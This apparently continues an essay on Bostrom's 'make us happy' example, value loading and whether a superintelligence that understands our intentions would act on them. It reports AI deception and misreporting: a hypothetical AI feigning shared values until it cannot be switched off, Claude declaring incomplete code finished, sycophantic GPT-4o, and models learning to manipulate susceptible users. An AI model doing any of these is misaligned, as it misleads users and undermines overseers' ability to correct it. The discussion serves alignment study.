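The main subject of Bostrom's paper is whether two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He thinks they have two. If they shared one, making a copy of a brain in agony would add no pain. And if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could cause any pain.

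Most of his cases involve two brains or computers running side by side. He does not discuss one machine running the same minute repeatedly, but one of his examples comes close. If identical experiences counted only once, he says, your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that had already occurred elsewhere. He finds this absurd. If an identical experience in the distant past doesn't prevent yours tonight, one a minute ago shouldn't either. By this reasoning, every replay adds another minute of bliss.

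However, the machine would probably have to run the minute afresh each time rather than play back a recording. Bostrom suggests in the same paper that a computer isn't carrying out a computation if its parts go through the right states by luck, without responding properly to their inputs. A recording doesn't go through its states by luck, but its parts don't respond to inputs either, so playing it back might produce no experience.

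Even if each run produces a new experience, repeating the minute may not make the person any better off. They don't remember the previous run, so the millionth feels the same as the first. This prevents boredom, which is an advantage over electrodes. But the person also never lives through more than a minute, so one could reasonably say they have had only one very good minute.

In the earlier comparison, the loop's score would then fall from 14.4 million a day to a total of 10, however long it ran. An ordinary good day scores 960, and more good days can add to that.

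An AI that was unsure whether replays count might still choose the loop. Electrodes score 14,400 a day, so over one day the loop has the higher expected score if the AI sees more than about a one in a thousand chance that replays count. Doubts about identity and consciousness lower the loop's expected score further. If the AI gives one chance in ten to the upload being the same person, one in ten to its being conscious and one in ten to replays counting, and treats these as independent, the loop and the electrodes have about the same expected score. But the AI could largely avoid the question about replays by making each minute slightly different from the last, and it would give up very little by doing so.

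## Would an AI that understood us still do it?

The most common objection to Bostrom's example is that a superintelligence would know we didn't mean this. A machine that could upload a human mind could surely work out that nobody who asks to be happy wants to become a one-minute recording.

Bostrom raises this objection himself on page 121 and grants most of it. The AI may understand what its programmers meant. But its final goal is to make us happy, as their code defines happiness, not to do what they meant when they wrote the code. It therefore cares about their intentions only as a means to that goal. It might study those intentions so that it can pretend to share them until the programmers can no longer switch it off.

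### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore published his attack on such scenarios a few months before Bostrom's book appeared, so he addresses earlier examples, the dopamine drip and Muehlhauser and Helm's genie. He thinks the kind of machine they describe is impossible.

He argues that such an AI must act on its conclusions as though its reasoning could never go wrong. But any intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong because many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundaries, new information overturns old beliefs, and it has to cut its searches short, which sometimes affects the answer. When its programmers tell it that the drip plan comes from a design error, it has every reason to believe them, so the scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

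Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He blames it on the idea of an AI that stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates how to satisfy them as fully as possible. He points out that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine like that, while the roughly seven billion existing examples of general intelligence were humans, whose minds choose an action by balancing many weak constraints at once. He predicts that the calculating machine would notice the contradiction in its own design and rebuild itself to work more like a human mind.

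Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013, with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A superintelligence would understand our wishes, perhaps better than we do, but that understanding would change what it does only if its goal refers to those wishes.

This seems right about Bostrom's AI. An AI can doubt all its beliefs and still have no reason to change its goal. Because Bostrom's AI knows it makes mistakes, it will check again whether the electrodes are in the right place and really produce pleasure. When the programmers protest, it learns something about them but nothing that makes the electrodes less pleasant, so it has no reason to think it has chosen badly by its own standard.

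Loosemore's argument works much better against an AI whose goal is to do whatever its programmers meant by "happy". For that AI, a protest is evidence about the goal. How sure it must be of the goal before it operates depends on the stakes, as the invented scores from the earlier table show. Suppose the programmers meant either the pleasure formula, on which electrodes score 14,400 and an ordinary good day 960, or something broader, on which electrodes score nothing and the good day still scores 960. The AI will prefer the electrodes if it thinks the chance that they meant the formula is more than one in fifteen. For the bliss loop, one chance in 15,000 is enough. But if the broader meaning treats forced electrodes as a serious harm and scores them at minus 14,400, the AI has to be more than 53 per cent sure of the formula before it will operate. In each case, it could also ask the programmers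 what they meant.

Loosemore also makes a good point when he asks why Yudkowsky's AI, if it has to check with its programmers before it acts, rewires their brains before checking. If the AI checks only to get approval, rewiring them gets it more approval. But a rule that it must check before every action would also cover brain surgery on the programmers. Yudkowsky's example is therefore an objection to making approval the goal but not, without further argument, to requiring the AI to check first.

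### When does the AI learn what we mean?

Even if a goal that refers to our meaning would solve the problem, it would be hard to give an AI that goal. Bostrom's explanation in chapter 12 is largely about timing. He uses the term "value loading" for the task of giving an AI an intended value as a final goal. An early AI may be too simple to represent anything as complicated as human happiness. A later one may represent it easily, but by then it already has some other final goal and may be able to stop anyone from replacing it.

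Bensinger makes the same point about the obvious shortcut of telling a simple AI to adopt our values as soon as it is clever enough to understand them. Somebody has to write that instruction in code too, before the clever AI exists to help.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can discuss happiness, consent and the difference between a wish and its literal wording, although none of them is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He said they had expected it to be hard to produce an explicit standard that people could inspect and that would sort good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. He was not claiming that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand us. He thought GPT-4 was already close to being such a standard, because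 anyone could describe an outcome to it and ask whether it was good. He left open how to make an AI care about the answers.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said he had always been talking about getting something into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting it into the AI's predictions. He has since added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his old essay about a device that grants wishes literally. In the essay, a man asks the device to move his mother far from the centre of a burning building, and it blows the building up. In the note, from May 2024, he wrote that the story is about the complexity of what we would have to get a superintelligence to want, not about what it could predict.

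Another of Barnett's critics remarked that a programmer could also write a very short program that rings a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Nobody would think this had solved much. The comparison is a little unfair, since a language model can judge a million plans a day and a stranger on the telephone cannot. But it does show that we still need a way to make the judgement control what the AI does.

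*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* suggests how developers might use an AI's understanding of human concepts to set its goal. The title comes from a phrase that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used in a public debate. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine cleverer than humans in every respect that would fix climate change by eliminating people, as if it couldn't see why we had asked. The essay replies that seeing why we asked does not make the machine want what we want. But it also argues that Bostrom's generation expected AI to improve too suddenly for anyone to intervene, whereas neural networks have improved fairly steadily so far. Developers could therefore pause training when a model understands human concepts but is not yet dangerous, and make one of those concepts its goal. The essay acknowledges that it is unsettled whether the goal would survive further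 learning.

### An argument about one sentence

People have argued about whether page 121 is out of date. In a list of ideas that events have overtaken, John David Pressman's *Varieties of Doom* (2025) says that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. As evidence that Bostrom was wrong, it quotes his line that the AI may understand that this is not what we meant.

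Readers objected that the quotation contradicts the point Pressman used it to support. He replied that he meant an earlier moment, when the programmers write the goal. He argued that they would use a good representation of happiness if they had one then. Since Bostrom's programmers end up with a bad one, Pressman reasoned, Bostrom must have expected a good one to arrive too late. Pressman later stated his claim more clearly, saying that developers can have a rich representation of happiness at the start of the training that sets an AI's goals.

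The readers were right about the sentence, and Pressman was mostly right about the book. Hardly anyone would now define happiness by hand in computer code, as Bostrom expected a programmer to do. But Bostrom sets that difficulty aside in the example on page 120. A better concept of happiness helps only if it excludes the electrodes, and some respectable accounts of happiness don't exclude them. An AI could understand the word "happy" as well as any philosopher and still do something terrible to make us happy, because its programmers also wanted things other than happiness.

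Pressman also doesn't think the problem has gone away. He expects bad results if developers just train an AI to score well with a language model as judge. His essay explains that the harder a system searches for the plan that best fits a description of a goal, the more it exploits accidental features of the description. Yudkowsky's smileys illustrate the same fear. A model that judges ordinary plans reliably may still misjudge the strangest plan in a billion.

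### What GPT-4o said about curing cancer

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tests the objection on a real system. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence has the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible and gives tumours to every living person to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everybody, it refused, replying that the point was to save lives, not to create unnecessary harm.

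Thorstad concludes that we should not assume a future superintelligence would need to be given its goals as crude, hard-coded instructions. He accepts that AIs will have somewhat faulty goals. For example, one system was rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he says mild faults don't threaten humanity, and an AI that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned but not worth worrying about. People who predict catastrophe have to show that an AI would care far too little about our losing control, or care so much about something else that our losing control would hardly matter to it.

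That demand is fair, but the experiment is weak evidence that they can't meet it. Thorstad typed a sentence into a conversation with GPT-4o, which did not give it a final goal in Bostrom's sense, and the model answered as OpenAI had trained it to. Bostrom's AI would give the same reply while it was weak, since telling people about the electrodes would get it switched off. The answer is good evidence that GPT-4o knows why the tumour plan is wrong, but Bostrom never doubted that a superintelligence would know this.

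It is some evidence of more than that. Developers now direct many AI agents with written instructions, and if those agents act on the sensible reading as reliably as GPT-4o described it, crude goals are less of a worry than they were in 2014. But we have to test this by observing what the agents do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes a case in which users gave a version of Anthropic's Claude a few examples of untrusted functions and asked it to write code to find such functions. It wrote code that found only those examples and said the job was complete. When users pointed this out, it apologised and did the same thing again.

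### Machines that learn to please

Some developers have trained AI systems on people's approval, which is about as close as anyone has come to giving an AI the goal "make us happy". On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

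The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, says the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but users in trials liked it, which persuaded the company to go ahead.

This is recognisably Bostrom's pattern on a small scale. The company wanted to help people and rewarded something that usually goes with helping them, and the model learned an easier way to get the reward. But nothing in the episode suggests that GPT-4o had a plan or wanted anybody to be happy, and OpenAI could simply withdraw it.

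In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everybody else, so a developer who checked a handful of ordinary conversations could easily miss the manipulation. The project sponsor's AI also looks well behaved to the people checking it, although the models in the experiment were responding to different users rather than waiting for a chance to take over.

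Neither case separates what a model knows from what it pursues, which is the distinction that page 121 depends on.

### A chatbot that wants delighted users

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an extreme case in chapter 4 of their book. A company called Galvanic trains a chatbot, Mink, to delight its users so that they will keep paying for it. Suppose Mink becomes very powerful and wants exactly what its training rewarded. To produce delight with few resources, it would keep people on drugs, or breed them to be easily delighted and house them in cages. Mink would know that the executives never meant this, but it wouldn't care, just as a person can learn that people evolved to like sweetness because it signalled energy in food, and still enjoy an artificial sweetener.

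This is very nearly Bostrom's story, but they tell it as a fairy tale, because they think it is too much to hope that an AI would want exactly what its makers trained it to want. When they add one small complication, Mink, the AI in the story, prefers artificial conversation partners that never get sad and has no use for people. With a different complication, it prefers meaningless strings of text. They stress that none of these versions is a prediction. But if they are right that training produces goals nobody can foresee, the electrodes are an unlikely ending, because that ending requires an AI that still cares about human happiness in some form.

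Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for having children and produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith (2025) disputes the comparison in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he started a job at Anthropic. He points out that evolution could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in its training. Carlsmith admits that it can have these concepts without caring about them, but having them makes it more likely that its motives will be built around them.

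He also thinks people ask too much of an AI's goals. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI that pursues even slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough will produce a world with almost nothing in it that we value. But he doesn't think anyone should build that AI. He thinks developers should aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as deceive its makers or take power from them.

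An AI that will not operate on anybody without consent can be wrong about a great deal and still not implant the electrodes. Its theory of happiness can be as crude as Bostrom's formula, and its reasons for refusing can differ from ours, as long as it refuses every time it has the opportunity to operate without consent. Loosemore's rule about checking first becomes useful again here.

The facial-muscle example has already illustrated the weakness of such refusals. An AI that also has some long-term goal may look for the nearest plan its refusals don't cover, such as persuading everyone to volunteer. Carlsmith concedes this, and also that strange motives would make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, mainly because today's models behave fairly well in unfamiliar situations, and he complains that pessimists count every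 bad incident as evidence and ignore the good ones. But he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in machines cleverer than we are.

### A goal that refers to what we meant

Straight after his answer on page 121, Bostrom says that the idea of an AI that does what we meant deserves further exploration, and he returns to it in chapter 13. There he favours what he calls indirect normativity. The programmers describe a way of finding out what is valuable, instead of writing it down themselves, and leave most of the investigation to the AI. In place of "make us happy", they might ask the AI to do whatever they would have had most reason to ask it to do.

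If the AI's goal is to do what we meant, its understanding of people is no longer merely instrumental. The better it understands them, the better it does what they want, so the objection that it must know what we meant now has some force. Language models make this goal more practical than it looked in 2014, because programmers no longer have to define "meant" in terms of memory registers.

The programmers have to say whose meaning counts, and when. If the AI's goal is to do what people mean at the time it acts, it could operate on them until they meant something easy to achieve. Tying the goal to what the programmers meant on the day they wrote it prevents this, since later surgery can't change what they meant then. But they will not have thought about every case. The man in Tübingen asked for a little more voltage so that he could be a little happier, and his doctor refused. If somebody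 had told an AI to make the man happy in the sense they meant, it is not obvious whether the AI would have to side with him or with his doctor.
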